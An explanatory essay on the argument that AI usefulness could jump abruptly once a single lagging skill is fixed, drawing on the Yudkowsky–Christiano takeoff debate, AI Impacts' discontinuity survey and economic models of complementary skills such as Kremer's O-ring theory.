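# Complementary skills and the missing-piece argument for abrupt AI capability gains

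## What does the missing-piece argument claim?

The missing-piece argument claims that artificial intelligence might become more useful abruptly, when developers supply one skill that an otherwise capable system has lacked. Take an AI office assistant that drafts letters well but doesn't retain corrections overnight. On Monday its user explains that the firm always quotes prices with tax, and that "the Leeds account" means two different customers. On Tuesday the user has to explain it all again. After two weeks the user may well decide that it is quicker to write the letters by hand, which leaves the assistant's drafting skill with very little value. If an update then lets the assistant keep its corrections, the user can hand over the whole correspondence, even though the assistant writes no better than before.

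People who apply the argument to real AI systems think something like this could happen on a large scale. They usually suggest that the missing piece is long-term memory, reliable planning or learning on the job (the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel favours the last).

A *skill* is anything a system does, such as drafting or remembering, that someone could test or improve separately. Skills are *complements* when each is worth more if the others are good. The *bottleneck* is the skill that currently limits output, so improving any other skill adds little. The forgetful assistant's bottleneck is memory, so improving its prose style would change nothing. A *missing piece* is an extreme bottleneck, a single skill or component whose absence holds down the output of an otherwise ready system.

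Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The skills that the work demands are strong complements, so a system that lacks one of them produces little however good the others are.
2. One skill lags far behind the rest.
3. That skill, when it comes, comes quickly.
4. Until it comes, nothing else does its job.

If all four are true, usefulness should rise suddenly. If any one is false, the argument no longer predicts a jump, though one might still happen for another reason. If the skills are only weak complements, the forgetful assistant was already providing most of its value, and memory adds a modest amount. If the assistant also cannot tell which letters are urgent, that still limits its usefulness after it gains memory. If memory improves a little every year, the user hands over a little more work every year. And if the user already pastes in a page of standing instructions each morning,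 most of the benefit is there before the update, which saves only the pasting. Such a page is a *workaround*, meaning a person, tool or changed procedure that does the part a system cannot do.

### What counts as a jump

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), a survey of arguments by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, offers a convenient way to measure how sudden a gain is. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do the whole range of human intellectual work.) It defines a *discontinuity* as a single advance that puts some measure substantially above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. If a score had been rising by two points a year and one advance added ten, the discontinuity would be five years. The group's example is computer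 chess in 2007, when ratings jumped by a bit over five years' worth of progress. The figure always involves judgment, because someone has to choose the trend line. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and the group had verified only around five of them when it wrote the page.

AI progress could be fast enough to upend an economy without being discontinuous. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. The post compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

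Discontinuities can also be too easy to find if the measure starts from zero. AI Impacts excludes such measures because, for example, the first scooter of a new brand takes the number of those scooters from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress but is of no interest. In the assistant example, "corrections remembered overnight" likewise jumps from zero on the day of the update. A broader measure, such as hours of work saved, would be a fairer test. It was already above zero before the update, because the user got some good letters on Monday.

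A jump can also be in *capability*, which is what a system can do on a test, or in *value*, which is what people gain from its work or pay for it. Either can jump without the other. Boats might improve steadily for decades until one of them can reach the next island, at which point their usefulness jumps but their range does not. Nuclear weapons are arguably an example of the reverse, since explosive power per unit of mass jumped but cost-effectiveness did not obviously do so. The missing-piece argument is mainly about value. It requires the lagging skill to improve quickly, but its main prediction is a jump in how useful the whole system is.

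### Gears and chimpanzees

The image behind the argument comes from *Hard Takeoff* (2008), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, wrote during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast AI might improve. Humans and chimpanzees share some 95% of their DNA but differ enormously in what they can do. Yudkowsky took this as a slight hint that general intelligence has a critical threshold, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

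He hedged the suggestion heavily. The two lines split long enough ago for a good deal of complex adaptation to occur, so the difference between them could be the sum of many changes. Eight days earlier, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he had guessed at a cascade in which modelling other minds led to better self-modelling and, after several more steps, to language, politics and sexual selection for wit. If that is what happened, each improvement made the next more likely, and no single one was the missing piece. He also allowed that perhaps none of this applies to AI that programmers build.

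*Hard Takeoff* acknowledges that the image of a missing gear cannot be literally true of evolution. A gear goes missing when somebody removes it from a machine designed around it, but natural selection does not design organisms around parts they have yet to acquire. *Hard Takeoff* does not explain why, but presumably every intermediate form had to survive and breed with the parts it had.

This caveat weakens the argument about AI less than one might expect, because engineers, unlike natural selection, can build most of a machine and keep it unused until they have the last part. It is less clear whether AI developers have done that. People already pay for AI systems and use them daily, which they wouldn't do if the systems were useless without the missing part. So the argument has to be that present systems produce something, but far less than they could.

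Most of the later dispute was about the comparison with chimpanzees. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave what became the standard reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so the abruptness of the human case tells us little about a process that does select for usefulness, as AI developers will at every stage. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates this into two claims, either of which could be wrong: that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured cultural ability all along, and that people really will keep pursuing whatever makes AI more capable. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about the essay, Yudkowsky answered that evolution reached humans by adding fairly few genes to something like a chimpanzee, whatever it was selecting for, so there must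 be designs for which a small addition brings a very broad gain. That seems right as a point about what is possible, but it does not show that AI developers will find such a design before they have built and sold similar but weaker ones. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison altogether. He argues that the human leap had causes peculiar to evolution, under which each generation of animals loses what the last one learned.

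### A small part, or most of the machine

People often confuse the missing piece with the "secret sauce", one large insight that makes up most of intelligence. AI Impacts discusses the secret sauce under the name "one algorithm". If intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers might find it in very few steps, each of which would be enormous.

The missing piece can be small and need not be a conceptual breakthrough. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page on the debate, treats this as the main distinction. It quotes Yudkowsky's remark that some simple gears might make up 2% of a machine's mass, yet removing them would reduce its performance by far more than 2%. His example is feral children, who have human brains but missed the culture that normally goes into them. He adds that such shallow "software" would probably not take long to redevelop. Elsewhere he writes as if a deep discovery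 about how minds work will be decisive, and the wiki page reasonably concludes that his view is ambiguous.

The two ideas imply different things about AI before a jump. If AI lacks a secret sauce, it should be poor at nearly everything that takes real intelligence, whereas if it lacks a missing piece, it should do well when its skills are tested one at a time but disappoint when put to work. A secret sauce would also be valuable with very little around it, while a missing piece would not. For example, a perfect record of the user's corrections only stores information unless there is also a program that can write letters. Evidence that current systems already have strong separate skills counts somewhat in favour of a missing piece and somewhat against a secret sauce, so anyone predicting a jump cannot freely use both ideas.

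### The arguments of 2018

By February 2018, people had been arguing for years, often in private, about whether AI would make such a jump. Katja Grace of AI Impacts introduced the group's survey that month in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018). She noted that Christiano had basically the same idea at the same time. She did not find any of the arguments for a discontinuity very compelling, but because many people who had thought about the question disagreed with her, she supposed she was missing something. Two items in the survey come close to the missing-piece argument.

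One is "uneven skills". To replace a person at a task, a machine needs a minimum ability on every dimension of it, and by the time its worst dimension is good enough, it may be far better than people on the others. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to drive in all circumstances, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety might jump when such cars become common.

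AI Impacts has two objections. First, replacing one kind of process with another is common and large discontinuities are rare, so the pattern cannot produce large discontinuities very often. Second, the machine seldom has to replace the person all at once. Drivers have used computers to navigate for years, so self-driving cars will bring no jump in navigation. Christiano likewise expects people to cover for what AI lacks. But AI Impacts concedes that this does not work for every skill. If a computer thinks quickly but cannot drive safely, a human driver cannot make use of its speed. The missing-piece argument therefore still holds, but only where nobody can use the machine's strengths until its weakness is gone.

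The other item is "payoff thresholds", the case of the boat and the island. This idea is broader than the missing piece because the boat that arrives does not need a new part. It only has to be slightly better than the last one, at a point where a small improvement makes a large difference.

The economic objection to it is that if people expect an improvement to pay off hugely, they will put effort into it early, and that effort will use up much of the gain. Suppose that guns now fire at 100 metres per second, and that a gun firing at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful as one firing at just under 500. Manufacturers would then spend money on the faster gun up to the point where it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. When it appeared, the speed of guns would jump, but the price would also be far higher, so buyers would get hardly any more value for money.

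AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and does not claim to know how well the facts support it. The argument rests on at least two assumptions. The first is that people know where the threshold is, which *Missing gear for intelligence* treats as an open question. This seems safe enough to assume for the forgetful assistant, because anyone who has used it for two days will have noticed that it forgets. The second is that the effort can lead to progress, which it may not if the skill requires an idea that nobody has had.

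Christiano's own, simpler argument against a jump is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world nearly as much. He still expects rapid growth, with world output doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Applied to the assistant, his argument implies that an unreliable memory will come before a reliable one and that users will get some benefit from it.

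Yudkowsky called the inference from "slightly worse" to "nearly as much" invalid. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he objects that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability. He says AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added only a little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in how well machines played. He also argues that effects on the world are not proportional to ability. For example, no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

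Yudkowsky is right, as a matter of logic, that the share of the parts a system has does not determine the share of the output it produces. The two can differ widely when the parts are strong complements. But Christiano can accept this as long as poor versions of the last part are worth something, and whether they are depends on the work. Suppose the assistant remembers half of the corrections it is given. If the user can see which half, they have half as much explaining to do, so the partial memory already has some of the value of a full one. If the user cannot tell, somebody still has to check every letter, and the memory is worth almost nothing until it is nearly complete.

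## Why does the weakest skill limit output, and when does fixing it cause a jump?

How much a weak skill limits a system's output depends on how the skills combine, and economists have several formulas for this. In the four below, a system has $n$ skills, and $q_i$ is the quality of skill $i$, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). $Y$ is output, as a share of what a system with perfect skills would produce.

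### Four ways of combining skills

The simplest formula is the average:

$$Y = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n}{n}$$

Averaging skill levels works when a job consists of separate tasks. If an AI office assistant is bad at booking travel, its letters are no worse, and better letters can fully make up for worse bookings. Forecasts of how AI will affect different occupations often rely on this kind of average across the tasks in each job. aleximas objects in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the tasks in most real jobs are not separate. For example, a restaurant has no use for a cook who gets most of the recipe right.

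The constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula, or CES, covers the range between full compensation and none:

$$Y = \left(\frac{q_1^{\rho} + q_2^{\rho} + \dots + q_n^{\rho}}{n}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one skill makes up for less of another, and $\rho$ (rho) is shorthand for writing $\sigma$ in an exponent. Dividing by $n$ gives every skill equal weight. Output approaches the average of the skills as $\sigma$ grows very large, and the level of the weakest skill as $\sigma$ falls towards 0. When $\sigma$ is 1, the exponent $1/\rho$ has no value, so economists use the limit, which is the geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ skills). When $\sigma$ is below 1, they call the skills *gross complements*. Writing a research report may be work of this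 sort, since thorough research can partly make up for clumsy prose, but not for prose that nobody can follow.

The third formula is the product:

$$Y = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

Multiplying success rates fits work in which every step has to go right. If the assistant picks the right customer nine times in ten and the right price nine times in ten, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, only 81% of its letters have both right.

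The last function is the minimum, $Y = \min(q_1, \dots, q_n)$, where output equals the weakest skill. It fits work that needs its inputs in matching quantities. Ten left shoes and three right shoes make three pairs, and an eleventh left shoe would not make a fourth.

*Entrepreneurship* (Lazear, 2003) applies the minimum to founders' incomes. Lazear assumed that founders must know enough about every side of a business to hire well for it, so a founder's income depends on the weaker of two skills, multiplied by a number for how highly the market values founders. An employee can specialise and earn according to the stronger skill. Suppose that two students have the same total on a university entrance test, one with 800 for mathematics and 400 for language, the other with 600 for each. In this model, the second student is more likely to start a business. Consistent with the theory, the best predictor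 of founding a business among Stanford business graduates was the number of different roles a person had held. Lazear concedes that his formulas are extreme and says he chose them for clarity.

An AI system with uneven skills could already sell well and still gain a great deal from a missing piece. Some customers want only letters and pay for the system's best skill, but those who want to hand over all their correspondence are limited by its weakest one.

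### Kremer's O-ring theory

The product became established in economics largely through *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993). The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the seals called O-rings, failed at the launch temperature. Kremer also gives milder examples, such as slightly flawed clothes, which sell at half price.

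He defines a worker's $q$ at a task as the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A $q$ of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or someone who always takes 5% off its value. The firm's expected output $E(y)$ is then

$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\,(q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n)\,nB$$

where $k$ is the firm's capital, such as machines, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 saying how strongly output responds to capital. There are $n$ tasks with one worker on each, and $B$ is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if everybody worked perfectly. The part in brackets is the product rule, and the rest only sets the scale.

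This formula assumes that mistakes in different tasks are independent and that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs are no substitute for a good one.

As a result, firms match good workers with good workers. Suppose two firms need two workers each, and the four available workers have $q$ values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If each firm hires one good worker and one poor one, each produces $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, for a total of 0.90. If one firm hires both good workers, the total is $0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06$. A good worker adds more next to another good worker, so the firm that already has one will bid more for the other. Kremer suggests this is why secretaries in investment banks earn more than those in retail banks.

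Small differences in quality also become large differences in output. With ten tasks, a staff whose $q$ is 0.95 on every task produces $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, of the maximum output, and a staff at 0.90 produces 35%. People who are about 5% worse at each task therefore produce 42% less. Capital widens the gap, because good workers waste less of it and firms give them more to work with. Once firms have adjusted how much capital they provide, output per worker is proportional to $q^{n/(1-\alpha)}$. If $\alpha$ is a third, the exponent rises from 10 to 15 and the weaker staff produce 56% less.

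Kremer offers this as part of the reason some countries are so much richer than others. Income per head in the United States was twenty times that of Bangladesh, even after adjusting for lower prices in Bangladesh. He also cites a study of early twentieth-century cotton mills, in which one New England worker did as much as nearly six workers in Greece, Japan, India or China on the same equipment. Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, adds that firms' purchases from each other make up about half of gross output, so a weak link in one industry also harms the industries it supplies.

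The evidence is indirect. Kremer lists ten patterns that fit his theory, but says each could have other causes. The theory shows how small differences in skill could have enormous effects, but it doesn't measure how closely output in any particular line of work matches the product of the skills involved. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models automation with the same multiplication, and there is the same question about how closely it fits real work.

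Kremer also describes cases where the basic formula fails. An aeroplane can carry a backup pilot. If either pilot can land it and their failures are independent, then a pilot with a $q$ of 0.1 and a backup with a $q$ of 0.9 have a combined $q$ of $1 - 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.91$. So a very weak skill may do little harm if somebody competent can take over. Inspection also helps. One of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. A badly prepared canvas therefore wasted some material but none of Rembrandt's time. By the same reasoning, a weak skill does the most damage at the end of a process, where it spoils all the earlier work.

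### One weak skill out of ten

Suppose a system has nine skills at 0.95 and one at 0.1, and its developers raise the weakest to 0.95. The four formulas give very different gains. The table uses an elasticity of 0.5 for the CES formula, so $\rho$ is −1 and the formula is a harmonic mean.

| How the skills combine | Output before | Output after | Output rises by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.865 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
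| CES, elasticity 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Product | 0.063 | 0.60 | 9.5 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.95 | 9.5 |

The missing-piece argument requires something like the last two rows. Even when skills are gross complements with an elasticity of 0.5, which an economist would call fairly strong, fixing the weak skill doesn't quite double output. If that skill started at 0.01 instead, the same CES formula would give a tenfold gain, so with moderate complements the size of the jump depends heavily on how weak the skill was. Under the average, output would still grow by a factor of only 1.11.

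The large gain under the product comes from how the product scales, not from a low elasticity of substitution. The product and the geometric mean both have an elasticity of exactly 1, yet under the geometric mean output rises only 1.25 times. Doubling all ten skills doubles the geometric mean but multiplies the product by 1,024. The product is so sensitive because it is proportional to each of the ten skills, which is also why errors compound over a long series of steps. Measuring an elasticity of 1 in a real workplace would therefore not show whether fixing the weak skill raises output by 25% or 850%.

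Kremer discusses a version that raises the product to a power below $1/n$, so that a given difference in everybody's skill makes a smaller difference in output. He considers the choice between versions an empirical question that presumably has different answers in different industries. The same must be true of the tasks people give to AI, so a system's output might depend on the average of its skills in one office and on their product in another.

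*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) shows how much a real system's overall score depends on the formula used to combine its skill scores. The paper uses ten skill scores for GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, including a zero for storing long-term memories. Their average is 58 out of 100, their geometric mean is 16 and their harmonic mean is 0. Fourati then simulates raising only the memory score to 30. This adds three points to the average, but on the same scores the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

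One shouldn't read much into the 16, because it depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were a hundred times larger, but still tiny, the 16 would become 25. Fourati's preferred summary, which averages over the formulas from harmonic to arithmetic, gives GPT-5 a score of 24. Fourati defends this summary by noting that 24 is closer than 58 to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. That is weak support, since percentages on different tests have no common scale. These formulas are also only ways of grading a system, and a lower score from a stricter formula is not evidence that the skills multiply when somebody uses the system.

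### When the gain is sudden

The factor of 9.5 compares output before and after the repair. It says nothing about how long the repair takes.

Under both the product and the minimum, output is proportional to the weakest skill for as long as it remains the weakest. Suppose that skill rises from 0.1 to 0.95 at 0.05 a year while the other nine stay at 0.95. Output then grows 9.5 times in a straight line over seventeen years. If the skill had been rising at that rate and then went from 0.1 to 0.95 in a single release, there would be a discontinuity of seventeen years in both the skill and output. Strong complementarity therefore makes the total gain large, but the gain is abrupt only if the skill itself jumps, which is the third premise of the argument.

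With a CES elasticity of 0.5, gradual improvement looks even less like a jump, because most of the benefit comes early. Raising the weak skill from 0.1 to 0.5 covers a little under half the distance to 0.95 but brings 82% of the gain in output. For work of that kind, the unreliable memory that Christiano expects to come before reliable memory would already bring most of the gain.

Value can still jump while the skill improves steadily if buyers insist on a minimum quality. Suppose they pay nothing for output below 0.5. Under the product formula, nine skills at 0.95 and a tenth at 0.75 give an output of 0.47, which is too low to sell. When the tenth skill reaches 0.80, output rises to 0.504 and buyers start paying. A threshold can have this effect under any of the four formulas, including the average, so it is a separate cause of jumps.

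Buyers don't always insist on a minimum quality. Kremer's flawed clothes still sell at half price, and restaurants of every quality stay in business. If each customer has a different threshold, sales grow gradually as the system passes one after another. A sharp threshold that most customers share seems most likely where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot, as with the assistant whose every letter someone would have to check.

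Kremer's formula also raises the question of how a system could end up with nine excellent skills and one terrible one. In his example, the quality of two tasks in an economy, say machine maintenance and accounting, each falls by half. Output falls by 75%, and so does the benefit of being better at any other task, which gives people less reason to train for those tasks. A developer whose product had one skill at 0.1 would likewise gain little by perfecting the other nine and a lot by improving the tenth. Perhaps the developer can sell the nine to customers who don't need the tenth. Or perhaps the tenth is a problem that more spending has not solved, which would be consistent with a later breakthrough.

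Firms sometimes remove this kind of bottleneck themselves. When McDonald's could not buy good enough beef in Russia and was not allowed to import it, the company arranged its own beef production. But Kremer notes that a firm that takes on more of the production chain has more places where things can go wrong.

### The next-weakest skill

So far the other nine skills have all been excellent. Suppose instead that the system has eight skills at 0.95, one at 0.3 and one at 0.1, and that developers again raise the weakest to 0.95.

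Under the minimum, output triples as the repaired skill rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Improving that skill further adds nothing, because the other weak skill, at 0.3, now sets the limit. If the developers had improved the 0.3 skill first, output would not have changed. Fourati considers the minimum impractical as a measure of progress largely because the score changes only when the worst skill does. In general, repairing one skill can multiply output by at most the ratio of the second-worst skill to the worst. Anyone who predicts a large jump on this basis needs to know how good the second-worst skill is, and a long list of things AI already does well doesn't help with that.

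The product has no such ceiling. Output still rises by a factor of 9.5, from 0.02 to 0.19, and repairing the skill at 0.3 afterwards multiplies it by a further 3.2. The order of the repairs doesn't affect the final result. The product has no bottleneck in the strict sense, because a 10% improvement in any skill raises output by 10%. The weakest skill differs only in having the most room to improve. Improving a skill that starts at 0.95 can raise output by at most about 5%, while improving one that starts at 0.1 can multiply it by ten.

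The second weak skill still limits the level of output. After its 9.5-fold rise, the system produces 0.19 of the maximum, whereas it would have produced 0.60 if the other nine skills had been sound. If customers pay nothing for output below 0.5, they will not buy the system at either 0.02 or 0.19, so the jump in capability adds nothing to its value.

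## What do economic models predict when the last tasks are automated?

The formulas so far leave out the people around the machine, who can move their time to whatever it does badly, rearrange the work so that its weaknesses matter less, or carry on without it. Economists have recently modelled these responses in single firms and in whole economies. In the single-firm models, a smooth improvement in AI can abruptly change who does the work, but the benefit of the change builds up gradually. The whole-economy models are mainly about how fast the economy could grow as machines take over more of the tasks.

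### A worker with a fixed amount of time

Gans and Goldfarb start from Kremer's product and add a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over a task at some given quality, the worker spends the same hours on fewer tasks. They call this the "focus" mechanism.

Suppose a clerk answers customers' letters, which means working out a price and writing the text. As a simplification, suppose the quality of each task equals the share of the day the clerk spends on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. (The numbers here and in the table below are illustrations, not Gans and Goldfarb's own.) The clerk does best by splitting the day equally, which gives an output of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If a machine of quality $m$ works out the prices, the clerk can spend the whole day on the text and do it perfectly, so output is $m \times 1 = m$. The machine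 is therefore worth using once $m$ passes 0.25, even though the clerk worked out prices at a quality of 0.5, because it frees half the clerk's day for writing.

Giving the machine both tasks would produce $m^2$, which is less than $m$ unless the machine is perfect. So the clerk keeps one task, and the clerk's time becomes more valuable. With a machine of quality 0.9, losing a tenth of the clerk's day reduces output by 0.09, compared with about 0.05 without the machine. This is how partial automation can raise labour income. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are complements, the usual AI exposure indices overstate how many workers AI will displace, because they add up the risk to each task separately.

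For adoption to be abrupt, the example needs a third task, say looking up the customer's account, and a price for the machines. Suppose hiring a machine costs 0.1 per task, in the same units as output. Without machines, the clerk spends a third of the day on each task.

| Tasks given to machines | Output | Output minus hire, at $m = 0.45$ | Output minus hire, at $m = 0.50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(1/3)^3 = 0.037$ | 0.037 | 0.037 |
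| One | $m \times (1/2)^2$ | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| Two | $m^2$ | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| Three | $m^3$ | −0.21 | −0.18 |

At a machine quality of 0.45 the firm uses no machines, and at 0.50 it uses two. It never uses just one, because one machine doesn't improve on the clerk working alone until quality reaches about 0.55, and by then two are better still. Each machine makes the other more useful, since the time they both free goes into the one remaining task. Gans and Goldfarb's general result is that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles even when machine quality improves smoothly.

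The firm switches at a quality of about 0.49. Output then jumps more than sixfold, from 0.037 to 0.237, but the two machines cost 0.2, so the firm is no better or worse off at that moment. Similarly, the buyers of fast guns in the AI Impacts example paid for nearly all of the improvement. The firm gains only afterwards, as the machines continue to improve.

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. A firm that can choose freely between an old arrangement and a new one will switch when the two are equally profitable. If the profit from each changes smoothly, the firm's profit starts changing at a different rate at the switch, but it doesn't jump. Profit can jump only if the machine improves suddenly or something stops the firm from switching at the right time.

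### Chains of steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of required steps. A person can do step $i$ by hand in time $t_i^M$, or have AI attempt it and spend time $t_i^A$ per attempt giving instructions and checking the result. Each attempt succeeds with probability $q_i$, and the person repeats the step until it works, so the person's expected time is $t_i^A / q_i$.

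If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one. Demirer and colleagues call such a run a *chain*. A data scientist might ask AI to fetch the data, analyse them and draft a report, and then read only the report. A chain from step $\ell$ to step $r$ takes an expected time of

$$\frac{t_r^A}{q_\ell \times q_{\ell+1} \times \dots \times q_r}$$

The product from O-ring theory appears here in the denominator. A longer chain needs fewer checks but fails more often, because every step has to succeed.

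One step that AI does badly can therefore keep a firm from using AI on the steps on either side. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two easy steps and two hard ones. If the times are in minutes, an easy step takes 8 by hand or 6 to check, and AI succeeds at it 70% of the time. A hard step takes 6 by hand or 3.5 to check, and AI succeeds 30% of the time. When easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI at all. An easy step on its own would take $6/0.7 = 8.6$ minutes with AI, which is slower than by hand, and having AI do several steps in a row before a check fails too often if one of them is hard. When the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both with a single check, in $6/(0.7 \times 0.7) = 12.2$ minutes instead of 16. The total for all four steps falls from 28 minutes to about 24, even though AI is no better at any of them.

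In a February version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues compared two kinds of teaching. A lecturer's background reading, slides and examples all come before the lecture, so AI can prepare them in one go. A tutor does similar tasks between a student's questions, and each question interrupts the chain of tasks.

The same formula shows how much a firm could gain by repairing the weak step. In an example with a hard step between two easy ones, the three steps take a total of 22 minutes by hand. If AI's success rate on the hard step rises from 30% to 95%, the best arrangement is a single chain that takes 12.9 minutes, a saving of 41%. Most of the time saved is on steps that AI could already do fairly well, much as the missing-piece argument suggests. But the saving isn't abrupt if the success rate rises gradually. It begins when the rate reaches about 36%, and by 70% the firm has three quarters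 of the benefit. The gain is also much smaller than the 9.5-fold rise in the last section, because people were already doing the work by hand.

AI will sometimes take over a step it does badly without getting any better at it. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps. The first takes a person 25 minutes to do by hand, and AI does it very reliably, but checking AI's work also takes 25 minutes. AI gets the second step right only 30% of the time, and the third is easy. If the firm assigns each step to whoever does it faster, people do the first two and the total is 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three and a person checks only the final result, the total is 15.6 minutes, even though about three attempts in four fail. A firm can tolerate an unreliable middle step if failures are easy to spot and the chain is quick to rerun. That seems realistic for code that can be checked with tests,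 but much less so for letters in which a wrong price looks just like the right one.

### Small improvements with large effects

Another example in the paper shows how the benefit of better AI depends on how good it already is. A job has two steps, and AI of general quality $\alpha$, from 0 to 1, succeeds with probability $\alpha$ at the easy one and $\alpha^{11}$ at the hard one. Below an $\alpha$ of 0.5, the firm uses no AI, so improvements are worth nothing. From 0.5 to about 0.92, it uses AI for the easy step only, and each improvement is worth a little less than the last. Above 0.92, it has AI do both steps in a chain, and improvements suddenly matter much more because they make both steps more reliable.

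With the times in the paper, the cost falls from 14 to 10.3 as $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 0.92, and then from 10.3 to 4 as $\alpha$ rises from 0.92 to 1. An extra 0.01 of quality lowers the cost by about 0.05 just before the threshold and by about 1.3 just after it. Demirer and colleagues call these returns non-monotone, meaning the benefit of further improvement falls for a while and then jumps up. The cost itself doesn't jump, for the same reason as before.

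An improvement that arrives in one release, however, can lower costs suddenly. If a new version takes $\alpha$ from 0.70 to 0.78, the cost falls by 5%, but if it goes from 0.90 to 0.98, the cost falls by 51%. So an advance that looks ordinary on a test of AI quality could have ten times the usual effect on a firm near a threshold. A firm that is slow to reorganise might also see a jump without any sudden advance. If it keeps doing the hard step by hand until $\alpha$ reaches 0.98, its cost halves on the day it changes over, because it gets all at once the savings it could have been getting earlier.

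Over a longer period, firms can also redraw the boundaries between jobs, and must then weigh the cost of handing work from one person to another. Demirer and colleagues assume that a firm pays for all the skills a job requires for as long as the job takes, even when the worker is using few of them. A professor who wipes the board earns a professor's wage while doing it, but fetching a cleaner in the middle of the lecture would cost more. AI that takes over skilled steps makes broad jobs cheaper, but it can also make hand-offs cheaper, and the model does not determine which effect is larger.

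To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could do, which it was doing, and in what order people did them. They took the steps from O\*NET, a database of the tasks in each American occupation, and combined them with human ratings of how much AI can help with each task and Anthropic's records of what people use its AI for. Because O\*NET doesn't include the order of tasks, they used process descriptions in which practitioners had recorded it, and separately had a language model order each occupation's tasks.

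Both sets of data fitted the theory. AI did consecutive steps far more often than chance would produce. It was more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also did the neighbouring ones. Among workflows with the same share of steps suitable for AI, it did fewer of those steps when they were more scattered. A language model made up the order of the steps, which is an obvious weakness, but Demirer and colleagues found that this order substantially matched those from practitioners and event logs. The finding about neighbouring steps could also arise because people who already have an AI tool open tend to use it for the next step, whether or not this saves a check. All three tests concern where people use AI, so they don't show that its benefits arrive in bursts.

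### Weak links in a whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the CES formula to the whole economy, with tasks as the inputs. In their main estimates, they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. People or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. They call the tasks weak links because even an unlimited amount of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

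They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some of the tasks. When the elasticity $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent $\rho$ in the CES formula is negative, so an input in unlimited supply adds nothing to the sum inside the brackets. If those tasks used to account for a share $s$ of all spending, the sum shrinks to $1 - s$ of what it was. Undoing the exponent gives

$$\frac{Y_{\text{after}}}{Y_{\text{before}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

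Software is about 2% of the American economy. Infinitely good software would therefore raise output by about 2% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, infinitely well. Output rises by a little under a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, rises by half with 0.5, and more than triples with 0.75. At an elasticity of 1, infinite productivity at any task, however minor, would make output infinite.

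These estimates assume that workers stay in their current tasks, which makes the estimated gains smaller than they could be. Suppose instead that AI did all cognitive work, and that everyone who used to do it moved to the tasks that still needed people and was as good at them as those already there. With an elasticity of 0.3, the same formula then gives a rise of 48%. This is the focus mechanism on the scale of an economy. The scenario is surely too optimistic about how quickly people can change occupations, for example from accountant to nurse, but it shows that the size of the gain depends on where workers go as well as on how capable the AI is.

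Jones and Tonetti also estimate that, historically, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Firms switch a task from a person to a machine when the costs are equal, so the gain comes not from the switch itself but from the machine's faster improvement afterward. If machines had continued to improve after 1950 but had taken over no further tasks, American private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

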